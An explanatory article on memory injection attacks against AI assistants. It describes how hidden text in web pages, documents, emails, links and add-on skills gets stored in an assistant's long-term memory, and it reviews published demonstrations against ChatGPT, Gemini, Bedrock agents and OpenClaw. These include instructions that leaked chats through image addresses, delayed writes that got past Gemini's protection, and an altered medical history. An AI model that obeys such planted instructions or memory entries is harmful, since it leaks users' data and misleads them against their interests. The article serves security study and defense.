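# Memory injection attacks on AI assistants and the comparison with implanted false memories

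## How an assistant's memory works and how outside text gets into it

Memory injection is an attack on AI assistants that keep notes between conversations, which ChatGPT began doing in April 2024. An attacker puts text on a web page, in a shared document or in an email. The assistant reads the text while doing an ordinary task for its user, and part of the text ends up in the assistant's notes. In a later conversation, the assistant uses the note as if it came from the user or from its own work. Many papers call the attack memory poisoning. Some researchers call the stored result a false memory, a term psychologists use for a person's memory of something that did not happen.

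### Why a language model needs a memory store

A large language model, the program behind a chatbot, produces each reply from its trained weights and its context. The weights do not change while people use the model. The context is the text the model receives at that moment, and it holds the conversation so far, any documents the user has attached and the instructions of the company that runs the service. None of that text carries over when the conversation ends. In an example from *Mem0* (Chhikara, Khant and colleagues, 2025), a user mentions in one conversation that they are vegetarian and avoid dairy, and an assistant without memory might still suggest chicken when the user asks for dinner ideas in another.

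A larger context window does not solve the problem. The models that Chhikara and colleagues list could take in from 128,000 tokens (words or fragments of words) to at least 10 million, the figure for Google's Gemini. Chhikara and colleagues argue that such sizes only postpone the problem, because months of conversation exceed any limit and a single remark about diet is easily lost among hours of talk about programming. In *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents*, Lin, Hao and colleagues (2026) make the more basic point that a context window of any size keeps nothing by itself for future interactions.

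Developers add a memory store to carry information from one session (one conversation or one task run) to the next. The system writes entries to this store, which is outside the model, and later copies some of them back into the context as text, alongside the user's message and everything else the model reads.

### Designs in use

In ChatGPT's original design, the model wrote its own notes. According to *Dreaming*, OpenAI's account of how the memory feature developed, ChatGPT saved memories only during a conversation and relied on strong cues, such as a request to remember a trip to Singapore in July. Embrace The Red's *ChatGPT*, a security researcher's blog post from 2024, describes the mechanics. The instructions that the model received at the start of each chat included a tool named "bio". When the model called this tool, the surrounding software saved a line of text. The instructions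 ended with the lines saved so far, so each later chat began with the notes in context. The user saw a "Memory updated" notice and could click it to read what the model had saved.

ChatGPT's memory now includes much more than that list. In April 2025 OpenAI added a background process it calls dreaming, which goes through past chats and compiles what seems relevant about the user without being asked. From then on, OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* distinguished "saved memories" from "chat history". A heavily revised version followed on 4 June 2026, as Bonifacic (2026) reported that day in *ChatGPT's memory is getting better, especially if you're on the free tier*. OpenAI's help page, *Memory in ChatGPT*, now refers to the explicit list as "legacy". Depending on plan and region, memory can also draw on files in the user's library and on connected apps such as Gmail. This gives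 outside text more ways into memory, since an inbox is mostly text written by other people. Users also have a harder time seeing everything in memory, because OpenAI describes the summary it shows them as a high-level view that may omit details ChatGPT can still use.

In other systems, a memory manager, which is a program or model separate from the assistant, decides what to keep. One example is Mem0, a memory system that developers can connect to their own agents. After each exchange, typically one user message and one reply, Mem0 gives a language model the new exchange, a running summary of the conversation and the most recent earlier messages (ten in the published tests). The model extracts candidate facts. For each one, Mem0 finds the most similar entries already in the store by comparing embeddings, which are lists of numbers that place texts of similar meaning close together. The model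 then decides whether to add the fact as a new entry, extend an existing entry, delete an entry that the new fact contradicts, or leave the store unchanged. A variant of Mem0 keeps a graph in which points represent people, places and things, and links represent the relations between them.

This type of manager reads the assistant's replies as well as the user's messages. If the assistant has just summarised a web page, sentences from that page can reach the manager even though the user never typed them.

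OpenClaw, a personal agent that can work with its user's email and files, stores its memory in ordinary text files. OpenClaw's *Memory overview* lists USER.md for stable preferences and MEMORY.md for lasting facts and decisions, both of which normally load at the start of a session. Dated daily notes record ongoing details, and the agent searches them when needed. A background process called dreaming moves useful material from the daily notes into MEMORY.md. The project's principle is "no hidden state", meaning that everything the agent remembers is in a file its owner can open and edit.

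Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell*, assume that owners seldom open the files, because people use such agents through a chat window and the files grow for weeks. These agents also run on a schedule, for example to check an inbox every hour while the user is away. Zhang and colleagues describe the result as a feedback loop in which the files shape what the agent reads at the start of a task, and the agent may rewrite the files during the task.

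### The common scheme in two lines

Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, describe memory of all these types with two formulas. The first covers the session in which the system stores something:

$$M' = M \cup W(U, M)$$

$M$ is the memory store before the session and $M'$ is the store after it. The user supplies $U = (q, d)$, where $q$ is the request and $d$ is any document, page or email that comes with it. The write function $W$ takes the input and the existing store and returns new entries. In ChatGPT's saved memories, the model itself carries out $W$ by deciding to call the tool, and in Mem0 the manager carries out $W$.

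The second formula covers a later session, with a new input $U'$:

$$y = G(U', R(U', M'))$$

The retrieval function $R$ selects entries from the store, and the language model $G$ produces the answer $y$ from the new input and those entries. Pulipaka and colleagues test three forms of $R$. The first picks the entries whose embeddings are closest to that of the user's question, as Mem0 does. The second uses a separate model to choose the relevant entries. The third and simplest puts every stored entry into the context, as they say ChatGPT does.

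The first formula is simplified in that its union sign can only add entries, whereas Mem0 also changes and deletes them. An attacker may want to delete an entry as much as add one. The important feature for memory injection is that the write function $W$ receives all of $U$, with the user's request and the outside document together, and the formula doesn't require it to record which of the two an entry came from.

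### Indirect prompt injection and the three steps of an attack

In indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in content that an assistant will read, and the assistant follows them as if its user had given them. This can work because the user's request and the outside content reach the model as one stretch of text. Developers train models to tell the two apart and put markers around outside content, but the model still has to distinguish them each time and can make mistakes.

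Without a memory store, the damage is usually limited to the session in which the assistant read the text. The assistant may leak some data or take a wrong action, but the next session starts clean. With a memory store, the hidden instruction can be to save a note instead, and the note remains after the page is gone. The attacker in *Hidden in Memory* controls only $d$. They cannot read or edit the store, have no access to the model's weights or its operator's instructions, and take no part in the later conversation. The text does not always need an explicit instruction, because an assistant or a memory manager may mistake a false statement for a fact worth keeping.

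An attack has to pass through three steps: write, retrieval and use. A harmless invented case, built around an example entry from Pulipaka and colleagues, illustrates each step.

A user asks an assistant to summarise a web page that compares soft drinks. The maker of Brand X has added a passage to the page to get AI assistants to record a preference for the brand. The assistant gives a decent summary and also writes "the user prefers Brand X" to its memory. ChatGPT's original design would do this through a tool call and show a small notice on the screen. In Mem0, the manager would select the entry for storage after the reply, and an agent that keeps its memory in text files would add a line to one of them. The user has never expressed an opinion about Brand X, and the entry does not mention the page.

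**Retrieval.** Three weeks later, the same user opens a new session and asks for a shopping list for a birthday party. The web page is no longer in the context. The system searches the memory store, finds an entry about drinks that is close in meaning to the request, and copies it into the context.

**Use.** The assistant puts Brand X on the list, perhaps remarking that the user likes it. Nothing in the conversation looks wrong, and the list is still what the user asked for.

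The attack can fail at any of these points. The assistant may treat the passage on the page as advertising and store nothing. If the user only asks about tax returns, a similarity search will rarely retrieve the entry. If the system loads every entry into every session, retrieval is certain, but the attack still depends on whether the model applies a drinks preference to the task at hand. A user who asks for the cheapest drinks may get them even with the planted entry in the context.

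Researchers therefore measure three rates. The injection rate is the share of trials in which the system stores an entry with the attacker's meaning. The retrieval rate is the share of stored entries that return in a later session, and the usage rate is the share of returned entries that change what the assistant does. If 100 users have their assistants summarise the drinks page, 80 assistants store the entry, 40 of those later retrieve it, and 30 of those act on it, the usage rate is 75%, but the whole attack has worked on 30% of users. Published figures may cover only part of this process. The 60–89% in the abstract of *Hidden in Memory*, for example, counts only cases in which the planted entry had already returned to the context.

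### Three kinds of planted entry

What the attacker gains, and who could notice the error, depends on what the planted entry contains.

The drinks case is an example of a **false fact or preference attributed to the user**. Zhang and colleagues test both facts and preferences, and both take the form of a statement about the user that omits its real source. Such an entry has no effect until a relevant task comes up. The user is the best judge of whether it is true and can correct it if they see it.

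A **standing instruction** tells the assistant what to do whenever a condition arises. OpenClaw's *Memory architecture* gives the example of a web page with text telling the agent to note, as important, that it should always run commands downloaded from the page's domain. Fact-checking is of little use here because an order is neither true nor false, so the order has to be judged by whether the person who gave it had any right to do so.

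In practice, a false preference differs little from a standing instruction. One example entry in *Hidden in Memory* states that the user always wants exported files uploaded to a certain outside address, which is worded as a preference but works as an instruction. OpenClaw's file format can turn a preference into an instruction, since preferences in USER.md are supposed to be written as directives that begin with words such as "Always" or "Never".

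Some attacks plant a **false record of the agent's own past work**. Agents often save accounts of how they carried out tasks so that they can reuse methods that worked. Lin and colleagues describe two attacks on such records. In MINJA, an attacker who can only send queries gets the agent to write the malicious record itself. In MemoryGraft, the attacker plants procedures that look like records of earlier successes, and the agent uses them to solve new tasks. In the drinks case, the false record could be a note that the agent compared three shops last month and found Brand X the best buy, which leads it to skip the comparison now. The user may not know whether the agent ever made that comparison, and only an independent log of the agent's actions could settle the question.

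### The comparison with human memory

In psychology, false-memory implantation means leading a person, through suggestion, to remember an event in their own life that did not happen. Source monitoring is the judgement a person makes about where a remembered item came from, for example whether they saw it, heard it, read it or imagined it. People can recall a claim correctly and still be mistaken about who made it. Lin and colleagues draw a conceptual analogy with this kind of error, observing that a claim from outside can reappear as an agent's own experience. The entry about Brand X fits this description, since it preserves what the page was written to make the assistant record and presents it as something learned about the user. Security researchers were already using similar vocabulary. Embrace The Red wrote of "fake memories" in 2024, and Zhang and colleagues call the attacker's target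 a "false memory". Software can store the information about a memory's source that a person has to reconstruct. OpenClaw's developers say that their system labels each indexed entry as coming from the owner, the agent, an untrusted source or the system itself, and stores the label where the text of the entry cannot alter it.

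## Demonstrations on ChatGPT, Gemini and other products

The drinks page is invented, but security researchers have carried out attacks of the same form on commercial products since May 2024. In these demonstrations, which they call proofs of concept, the researcher prepares a document or web page as an attacker would, gives it to the assistant as an ordinary user would, and publishes screenshots or a video of the result. The researchers described here also reported their findings to the vendors, and in most cases the vendor's response is known.

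### False facts in ChatGPT

Johann Rehberger, who writes the blog Embrace The Red, tested ChatGPT's memory soon after its release. He tried three ways of getting another person's text into a chat: a Google Doc that ChatGPT opened through a connected account, an uploaded image, and a web page that ChatGPT visited.

The Google Doc contained a list of false statements about the user. ChatGPT stored each one as a separate memory and drew on them in a new conversation. According to Futurism, the statements included claims that Rehberger was more than 100 years old and lived in the Matrix, the simulated world of the 1999 film. Techzine gives the age as 102. Rehberger could also create dozens of false memories at once, or make ChatGPT erase all its saved memories. Text in an uploaded image could also cause ChatGPT to store memories.

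Planting a memory through a web page was harder. ChatGPT read the page but at first did not call the memory tool, and Rehberger suspected that OpenAI had quietly added a protection to browsing. After more attempts he got an entry stored two or three times with one technique and a few times with another, which he called "flaky". He concluded that the protection probably depended on a language model recognising the attack. He found no fixed rule in the surrounding software that would block every memory write once outside text had entered the chat.

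ChatGPT showed a "Memory updated" notice above its reply, and Rehberger told users to watch for it. Anyone who clicked the notice could easily recognise his false facts, such as the user being 102 years old. A real attacker would more likely choose a plausible falsehood, such as the preference for Brand X.

OpenAI closed his report as a "Model Safety Issue" rather than a security vulnerability. Roughly, a safety issue concerns what a model says or does, while a security vulnerability lets an outsider do something unauthorized to a system. Rehberger thought his finding clearly belonged under security, because a stranger's document could add to or delete the data in a user's account. He wrote that he would like to understand OpenAI's reasoning.

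### SpAIware and what its fix closed

In June 2024 Rehberger sent OpenAI a second report, this time with an attack that stole data. He made it public at a security conference on 20 September and described it in Embrace The Red's *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)*.

The attack used ChatGPT's Mac app. When the user asked ChatGPT to look at a web page, hidden text on the page caused it to save an instruction in its memory to send everything the user typed, and every reply, to a server Rehberger controlled. ChatGPT loaded its saved memories into each new chat, so the leak continued in later conversations that had nothing to do with the page.

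The data left in requests for images. To display an image from the web, an app requests it from a server, and the address in that request can carry extra text. ChatGPT put the conversation into an image address, and the app sent it to the server when it tried to load the image. The image could be invisible, so the user saw an ordinary chat.

This way of stealing data was older than the memory feature. Rehberger reported it in April 2023, and that December OpenAI introduced a check on whether an address was safe to display. But the check ran inside each app, and at first only the web version had it. The iPhone app remained vulnerable, as did the Mac and Android apps when they came out in 2024.

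OpenAI fixed the ChatGPT Mac app in September 2024, in version 1.2024.247. The fix stopped the app from sending chat content to an outside server through images, although the address check still let some information through. Rehberger said that websites and documents could still write memory entries after the fix.

OpenAI's fix therefore stopped the data leak but did not stop an attacker from planting false facts, as in May 2024, which OpenAI had earlier classed as a safety issue. A wrong age or an invented preference affects ChatGPT's own replies, so the attacker does not need to extract any data.

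### Gemini and the delayed write

Google's Gemini had a stronger protection when Rehberger tested it in the autumn of 2024. It generally did not use sensitive tools, including the one that saves memories, while processing outside content. Its memory feature was then available only to paying subscribers.

Embrace The Red's *Hacking Gemini's Memory with Prompt Injection and Delayed Tool Invocation* describes how Rehberger got an entry stored anyway. The user uploaded a document about Albert Einstein and asked for a summary. Hidden text in the document made Gemini wait for the user's next reply before storing anything. The summary ended by offering to tell the user more. When the user answered, Gemini saved the attacker's claims about the user, apparently treating this as the user's request. The claims included a nickname, an age of 102 and a belief that the earth is flat. When Rehberger then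 asked Gemini how old he was, it answered from the planted entry.

The protection depended on whether Gemini was handling a document when it wrote to memory. By the time the user replied, Gemini was no longer handling the document, but the document's text was still in the context and had shaped the summary.

Gemini showed an on-screen indicator when it saved something, with a link to the page that lists saved information. Google received the report in December 2024, rated the risk as low in both likelihood and impact, and left open whether the product team would change anything. Rehberger accepted that the attack needs the user to continue the conversation, but thought this was "probably not that difficult" to achieve. He also objected that the effect on one person could be serious even if few people were affected. The case became public in February 2025, and the OECD's AI incident monitor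 has an entry from that month, *Hackers Exploit Prompt Injection to Corrupt Google Gemini's Memory* (2025).

Google had dealt with an earlier delayed attack on Gemini much as OpenAI dealt with SpAIware. According to Techzine, that attack sent data out through links, and Google limited Gemini's ability to display them. Google took no further steps against the underlying problem because there was no longer a known way to extract the data.

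### A travel agent on Amazon Bedrock

Amazon Bedrock is a cloud service on which companies can build their own agents. Royce Lu and Jay Chen of Unit 42, a research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, used it to build a travel assistant that could book and cancel trips and read websites. They described their attack on the assistant in *When AI Remembers Too Much*, which Unit 42 published in October 2025.

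When a session with a Bedrock agent ends, a language model writes a summary of it, whereas ChatGPT originally saved memories one line at a time during a conversation. The service can keep the summary for up to 365 days and adds it to the agent's instructions at the start of later sessions. Amazon's default settings instructed the summarising model to record the user's goals and the assistant's actions, and never to forget any detail. The model received a record of the session that included the full text of any web page the agent had fetched.

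The victim in the demonstration gave the assistant a link to a guide to national parks. The visible page and the assistant's answer were both harmless. The page also contained hidden text, unrelated to the user's question, that was written for the model that summarised the conversation after it ended. That model added the attacker's instructions to the summary as a "validation goal", next to the user's real goals.

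In the published scenario, the user came back several days later and booked a flight from Washington to Montana. The agent made the booking correctly, but it also sent the details to the attacker's server through the tool it used to read web pages. It gave the user no sign of this. A developer could have found the planted entry in Bedrock's logs, which can record each prompt and response.

Unit 42 discussed the work with Amazon before publication and agreed that it did not reveal a vulnerability in Bedrock itself. Lu and Chen had left Bedrock's Guardrails, an optional filter against this type of attack, switched off. Unit 42 relays Amazon's response that turning on such features easily mitigates the problem, but does not report testing the attack with the filter on. The demonstration therefore applies to agents whose developers have left the default summary instructions unchanged and have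 not added the protections. It does not show how many such agents exist.

### ChatGPT again: Tenable and LayerX

By late 2024 OpenAI had separated web browsing from memory. Researchers at the security company Tenable found that ChatGPT used a second model, called SearchGPT, to open web pages, and that this model had no access to the user's memories or conversation. A malicious page could mislead SearchGPT but in theory could not access the user's data.

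Tenable's *HackedGPT*, from November 2025, explains why the separation failed. ChatGPT read SearchGPT's answer as part of the conversation. If a web page could make SearchGPT include instructions in its answer, ChatGPT might follow them, including an instruction to save a memory. Tenable's researchers placed hidden instructions in the comment sections of blogs they had set up. An attacker without a website could do the same in the comments of a popular blog or news site.

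In the memory demonstration, ChatGPT saved a memory that the user wanted private information included in every response, in a form that would reach the attacker, and displayed a "Memory updated" notice. It then leaked data each time the user sent a message, in any conversation. The researchers extracted the data through a weakness in the address check that OpenAI had introduced in 2023.

Tenable showed the memory attack on GPT-4o. After OpenAI released GPT-5, Tenable confirmed that several of its other demonstrations still worked on the new model, but it published no GPT-5 example of the memory attack.

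OpenAI was slow to respond. The timeline in Tenable's formal notice of the flaw, *OpenAI ChatGPT “Command Memories” Injection via SearchGPT*, begins on 23 December 2024 with several days of messages about where to send the report. Tenable delivered the full details on 30 December and asked for an update six times between January and March 2025, but the timeline lists no substantive answer. In November Tenable wrote that it had worked with OpenAI to fix some of its findings, but did not say there whether the memory flaw was among them. The notice still described the flaw as unpatched in October 2026, but its last dated entry is from March 2025, and Tenable may not have updated it.

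On 27 October 2025, LayerX, another security company, announced an attack that put hidden instructions into ChatGPT's memory without ChatGPT having to read a document or a web page. A user who was already logged in to ChatGPT clicked a link to a malicious page, which made the browser send a forged request to ChatGPT. Browsers attach a user's login credentials to such requests automatically, so the request arrived as if the user had sent it. Web developers have long known this type of attack as cross-site request forgery.

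In LayerX's example, the user later asked ChatGPT to write a program, and ChatGPT wrote one that also downloaded code from the attacker's server and tried to run it. ChatGPT added a warning, but LayerX considered it easy to miss. LayerX conceded that ChatGPT might block the attempt in other cases.

Training a model to distrust outside text would not help against a forged request, because the request is made with the user's authority. A record of where the memory entry came from might list the user as the source. LayerX withheld the technical details, so outsiders can't tell whether the request changed the memory store directly or was disguised as a message from the user.

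LayerX presented the finding as a flaw in ChatGPT Atlas, the web browser that OpenAI had launched that month, although it affected ChatGPT users in any browser. LayerX argued that Atlas users are logged in by default and poorly protected against malicious pages. In its test of 103 such pages, Atlas stopped 5.8%, Chrome 47% and Edge 53%. The test covered malicious pages in general and did not measure how often the memory attack works.

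LayerX said it had reported the problem to OpenAI. The Hacker News' *New ChatGPT Atlas Browser* (2025), the news report on the case, quotes LayerX at length but includes no response from OpenAI. OpenAI's closest public statement came four days before LayerX's announcement, when Fortune (2025) asked about prompt injection in Atlas and the company pointed to general remarks about its systems for detecting and blocking attacks.

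### ZombieAgent

The security company Radware announced the ZombieAgent attack on 8 January 2026. According to the timeline in Radware's *ZombieAgent*, its researcher Zvika Babo reported it on 26 September 2025. Bugcrowd, which receives such reports for OpenAI, reproduced the attack four days later, and OpenAI fixed it on 16 December.

ChatGPT could by then connect to services such as Gmail and Google Drive, and OpenAI had added two restrictions on memory. Once ChatGPT had used a connected service in a chat, it could not use memory in the same chat, and it could not open web addresses that an attacker had stored in memory. Radware found that these restrictions did not cover every case. When a user shared a file containing hidden instructions, ChatGPT stored two standing rules. One was to read a particular email from the attacker before answering any message and follow its instructions. The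 other was to save any sensitive information the user mentioned.

ChatGPT then leaked data before every answer, including answers in new chats. The stored rule contained little more than a pointer to the email, so the attacker could presumably change ChatGPT's behaviour later by sending a new email, without changing the memory again. Rehberger had similarly noted in 2024 that the SpAIware technique could in principle be used to send ChatGPT new instructions.

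Radware also altered a user's stored medical history, after which ChatGPT gave misleading medical advice. This kind of attack can do harm without any data leaving the system. Of all these demonstrations, it comes closest to a false memory with serious consequences for the user, because ChatGPT would be answering a real health question from a history that an attacker had changed.

The version of ZombieAgent that wrote to memory required the user to share the attacker's file, though only once. News coverage often called ZombieAgent a "zero-click" attack, meaning that the victim does not have to open or click anything unusual. That label fits a related attack, in which ChatGPT reads a malicious email while working through the inbox and leaks data once. SecurityWeek's *‘ZombieAgent’ Attack Let Researchers Take Over ChatGPT* distinguishes the two attacks and gives the same date for the fix. Radware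 does not explain what OpenAI changed. The fix may have blocked the writing of the rules, the leak that followed, or both.

### How the cases compare

| Case | Planted entry | Notice of the change | Later status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embrace The Red, ChatGPT, May 2024 | False facts about the user | "Memory updated" | Writing still possible in September 2024 |
| Embrace The Red, SpAIware, September 2024 | Instruction to leak chats | Not described | Leak through images closed, writing left open |
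| Embrace The Red, Gemini, February 2025 | False facts about the user | Indicator with a link | No fix announced in the post |
| Unit 42, Bedrock, October 2025 | Instruction to leak bookings | None in the chat | Depends on each developer's settings |
| LayerX, ChatGPT, October 2025 | Instruction that affected generated code | None, according to LayerX | No fix announced |
| Tenable, ChatGPT, November 2025 | Instruction worded as a user preference | "Memory updated" | Some findings fixed, this one unclear |
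| Radware, ChatGPT, January 2026 | Standing rules, altered medical history | Not described | Fixed in December 2025 |

Most of the planted entries were instructions, which may reflect what persuades vendors to act more than what attackers would find useful. OpenAI dismissed Rehberger's demonstration of planted false facts but acted a few months later on his demonstration of a data leak, so a researcher who wants a fix has reason to demonstrate data theft. A false preference or an altered medical record is harder to present as a security failure because the product is using the stored fact as designed.

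The notices give users less protection than they might seem to. A notice appears when the entry is stored, which may be weeks before the entry has any effect, and while the user is thinking about something else, such as the contents of a document. It shows that memory has changed but not which page or file caused the change. A user who ignores it has to think to check the list of memories later. The Hacker News points out that the LayerX entries remain until the user deletes them in the settings.

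By the time of the later attacks, OpenAI and Google had restricted writing to memory, but outside text got past the restrictions in three of the cases. In Gemini, the write came after a reply from the user, and the model treated the write as the user's request. In Tenable's attack, the text reached ChatGPT inside an answer from SearchGPT. Radware's file got rules into memory even though OpenAI kept memory separate from connected services. Each restriction applied to a particular moment or channel, and none tracked the text from its source to the memory store. An assistant that did so could have refused the write in all three cases.

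Outsiders cannot easily establish whether the products still behave this way. For ChatGPT, the three reports show that outside text could write to memory in May 2024, at the end of that year and again in September 2025, so the problem outlasted at least one round of fixes. All three predate the revised memory system that OpenAI introduced in June 2026. Neither the successful attacks on the old list of saved memories nor the fix of December 2025 establishes whether the new system is vulnerable. Rehberger promised to update his Gemini post if Google made a change, and the post contains no such update. On Bedrock, an agent with the same settings and no filter would presumably still be open to the attack, since Amazon responded by recommending existing protections.

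### Frequency and harm

One success proves that an attack path exists in a product people use, but does not show how often the attack would work. Rehberger is unusually open about this, reporting two or three successes through browsing. Radware's timeline gives a "100% success rate" for an improved version of its attack, but not the number of attempts or the conditions. Estimating a rate for a live product takes repeated trials under fixed conditions, which researchers have since run.

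The researchers also acted as the victims: they uploaded the document, clicked the link, shared the file or answered the question at the end of the summary. Real users might not take these steps, and the demonstrations don't measure how many would. Rehberger and Google disagreed on this point about the Gemini attack, and neither published data that could settle it.

No case described here includes a victim outside the research team, although some accounts suggest otherwise. The summary in the OECD's *ZombieAgent Vulnerability Enables Data Theft and Account Takeover in ChatGPT* (2026) states that data theft occurred before OpenAI's fix. However, the OECD labels that summary as AI-generated, and Radware's technical account describes only demonstrations. Radware's press release (2026) quotes an executive who said that attackers were "already exploiting" the blind spot created by AI agents, but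 the release's legal notice classes that remark as a forward-looking statement, a category for plans and predictions.

Palo Alto Networks, Tenable, LayerX and Radware all sell security products and benefit from the publicity an alarming announcement brings, which is a reason to be careful with their claims about how widespread the danger is. Their commercial interest gives no reason to doubt that the attacks worked, and Bugcrowd independently reproduced Radware's. Microsoft searched the open web for such attacks, and its survey is better evidence of what people outside research teams have attempted.

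## Attempts found on the open web

On 10 February 2026, Microsoft's security researchers reported in *That helpful “Summarize with AI” button?* (2026) that companies were trying to get AI assistants to remember and recommend them by using links. The researchers named the practice AI Recommendation Poisoning. They came across the links while looking into prompt injection more generally, according to the notes to the Microsoft Threat Intelligence Podcast's *AI Recommendation Poisoning* (2026).

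The researchers reviewed links to AI assistants in email traffic over 60 days. They found 50 distinct prompts from 31 companies, all intended to influence an assistant's memory for promotional purposes. The post's opening summary gives "over 50" prompts and 14 industries, while the body gives 50 prompts and "more than a dozen" industries. This explains why Help Net Security's *That “summarize with AI” button might be manipulating you* (2026) reports 50 prompts and Search Engine Journal's *Microsoft* reports more than 50. The number of companies is the same throughout.

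### How the links work

Most major AI assistants accept a question as part of a web address, so a link can open the assistant with a request already filled in. Microsoft lists the address formats for Copilot, ChatGPT, Claude, Perplexity and Grok. One innocent use is a "Summarize with AI" button on a long article, which saves readers from copying the article's address into a chat window.

In the cases Microsoft found, the button offered only a summary, but the request behind it also contained an instruction for the assistant to remember the company, usually as a trusted source on its subject or one to cite in future. The most aggressive requests included whole passages of marketing copy for the assistant to remember.

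Microsoft's account of what happens after the click is inconsistent. In one passage, the request appears in the assistant's text box, which could leave the user to read it and press Enter. Elsewhere, Microsoft says the request runs automatically. Assistants may differ on this point. A user who has to submit the request could notice the extra sentence, but few people would read it closely if they expected only a request for a summary.

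These links deliver the attacker's text as the user's own message, whereas in the invented drinks case it reached the assistant as outside content, in a web page. An assistant that reliably ignores instructions in web pages could still obey text from a link, because people do ask assistants to remember things. A record of the memory's source would probably name the user, as it might after LayerX's forged request.

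Microsoft also describes attacks through hidden text in documents, emails and web pages, and through prompts that users are persuaded to paste. But every case in the trend it observed used links. The study is good evidence that businesses try to insert mentions of themselves into assistants' memories, but it does not show that anyone other than researchers does so through the text of the pages an assistant reads.

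### The companies and their tools

According to Microsoft, every case involved a real company and none involved hackers or scammers. The companies worked in fields such as finance, health, legal services, software, marketing and recipes, and one sold security products. Microsoft compares the practice to manipulating search rankings and to adware, software that keeps showing users unwanted advertisements.

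The researchers traced the trend to tools that Microsoft describes as freely available. One is CiteMET, a package of ready-made code for adding such buttons to a website. A March 2026 copy of the post also lists AI Share URL Creator, a web page that generates the links, but a September copy does not. The tools' makers advertised them as an "SEO growth hack for LLMs". SEO, or search engine optimisation, means getting a site to rank higher in search results. Website plugins that do the same thing as these tools have also appeared.

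The tools make it harder to judge what the companies intended. A marketing employee who installs a share button may not think of it as tampering with a stranger's data, and may never have read the request it sends. Microsoft does not report asking any of the 31 companies about this. Whatever the intent, a user who wanted a summary may now have an assistant that has stored a preference they never expressed.

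Microsoft adds that many of these sites have comment sections or forums, and that an assistant that has learned to trust a site might also trust what strangers post there. Microsoft offers no test of this conjecture, but Tenable's researchers had already used blog comments to pass instructions to ChatGPT.

### Attempts, stored entries and affected users

Microsoft counted only attempts, not how many entries assistants stored as a result or how many people received different answers because of them. News reports often conflate these numbers.

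Microsoft counted distinct prompts and the companies behind them, but did not publish the number of emails that contained each prompt. A given prompt might have gone out in a single message or in a newsletter with a million subscribers. Microsoft also did not say how many links to AI assistants it reviewed, so readers cannot calculate what share of them tried to add something to an assistant's memory.

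The true number of prompts in circulation could easily be higher than 50, because a review of email misses buttons that exist only on websites. Microsoft also published search queries that its customers can run on their own email to find links containing words such as "remember", "trusted" or "cite". If the researchers used a similar filter, they would have missed requests worded differently. Their observation that every prompt included a request for a lasting effect would then be partly a result of how they searched.

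Microsoft gives one example of a stored entry, from a demonstration with a fictional website. After the user clicks the button, the site appears as a trusted source in the memory list of an assistant that Microsoft does not name. For the real links, Microsoft reports only that their effectiveness and persistence varied between assistants and over time. Researchers could no longer reproduce several previously reported behaviours in Copilot, Microsoft's own assistant. Some of the 50 prompts may never have stored anything.

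Microsoft also did not publish a count of affected users. One of its queries compares the links with a log of what people in an organisation have clicked, so it could have counted clicks, but it published no results from that query. A click would not establish harm, because the attack could still fail when the memory is written, retrieved or used, and the user might not rely on the answer.

Microsoft's post describes people it labels as hypothetical, including a finance executive who commits millions to a supplier because of a planted recommendation, a business owner who loses the company's reserves in cryptocurrency, and a parent who gets a one-sided answer about an online game. The post opens with the executive's story and follows it with the words "This isn't a thought experiment", which is true of the attempts but not of the executive's loss.

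The OECD's incident monitor covers Microsoft's findings in *Microsoft Warns of Widespread AI Recommendation Poisoning Attacks* (2026). The summary, which the OECD labels as AI-generated, refers to "Over 50 companies", apparently using the number of prompts as the number of companies. It also presents biased recommendations as a result of the attacks, although Microsoft did not measure any. Microsoft encourages this reading by calling the technique "already widespread" and warning readers that their assistants may already be compromised. Attempts by 31 companies in two months are too many to be a few isolated experiments, but they cannot be used to estimate how many assistants contain a planted entry.

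### Add-ons and files

OpenClaw keeps its memory and standing instructions in text files that other software on the same computer can edit. Users can install add-ons called skills, many of which come from a public marketplace named ClawHub. A skill is a set of written instructions for the agent, often with code attached.

In *From Automation to Infection (Part II)* (2026), the malware-scanning service VirusTotal examined a skill called devinism. Users are asked on the skill's page to run an installation script. The script adds lines to SOUL.md, which describes the agent's personality, and to AGENTS.md, which sets rules for its behaviour. OpenClaw loads both files every time the agent runs. The added lines may remain and continue to influence the agent even after the user deletes the skill.

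The creator of devinism presents it as "the first AI religion" and as a harmless demonstration of how ideas spread between agents. VirusTotal treats it as a warning, because an attacker could use the same method to tell an agent to run commands without asking or to favour the attacker's websites. VirusTotal does not report how many people installed the skill.

VirusTotal describes a similar skill, wake-up, which adds a file that the agent has to process every four hours. The agent then contacts the author's server, where it can pick up new instructions. The skill also tells the agent to recruit other agents and tracks how many it has recruited. VirusTotal thought the skill looked like an art project or a social experiment, but considered the mechanism dangerous.

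The devinism script writes the lines itself and OpenClaw is certain to load them, so the attack does not depend on the agent's judgement about what to store. It is uncertain only whether the lines change what the agent does. The drawback for an attacker is that the user has to run a stranger's script on their own computer, and a script with that much access could steal the user's passwords instead.

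The Hacker News' *Researchers Find 341 Malicious ClawHub Skills Stealing Data from OpenClaw Users* (2026) reports that Koi Security checked 2,857 skills on ClawHub and found 341 malicious ones, about 12%. Nearly all of them, 335, tried to get users to install a program that steals passwords and other data from Apple computers. ClawHub then began screening skills with VirusTotal and its own scanner.

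Unit 42 studied the marketplace from February to May 2026 and found five malicious skills that the screening had not blocked. Unit 42 does not describe any of them as editing memory files. The publisher of one, money-radar, presented it as a tool for comparing banks, brokers and cryptocurrency exchanges. Each time a user consulted it, the agent fetched a list of about 60 products from the publisher's server, with instructions to use links that earned the publisher a commission. The publisher could change the list at any time. OpenClaw deleted all five skills after Unit 42 reported them.

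Money-radar had much the same commercial aim as the "Summarize with AI" links and achieved it without changing the assistant's memory, because an installed skill supplies its instructions each time it runs. For a skill's publisher, the main benefit of planting a memory entry is that it can remain after the skill is removed.

A criminal campaign in May 2026 came closer to an attack on memory. Socket, a company that scans software packages for malicious code, named it TrapDoor. It involved more than 34 packages, in over 384 versions, on three public services where programmers download code, according to The Hacker News (2026). The packages stole passwords, cloud credentials and cryptocurrency wallets. Notebookcheck reports that TrapDoor also placed files named CLAUDE.md and .cursorrules in software projects. Coding assistants read such files for project instructions. The planted files contained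 text, invisible to human readers, that presented the theft of secrets as a routine security scan.

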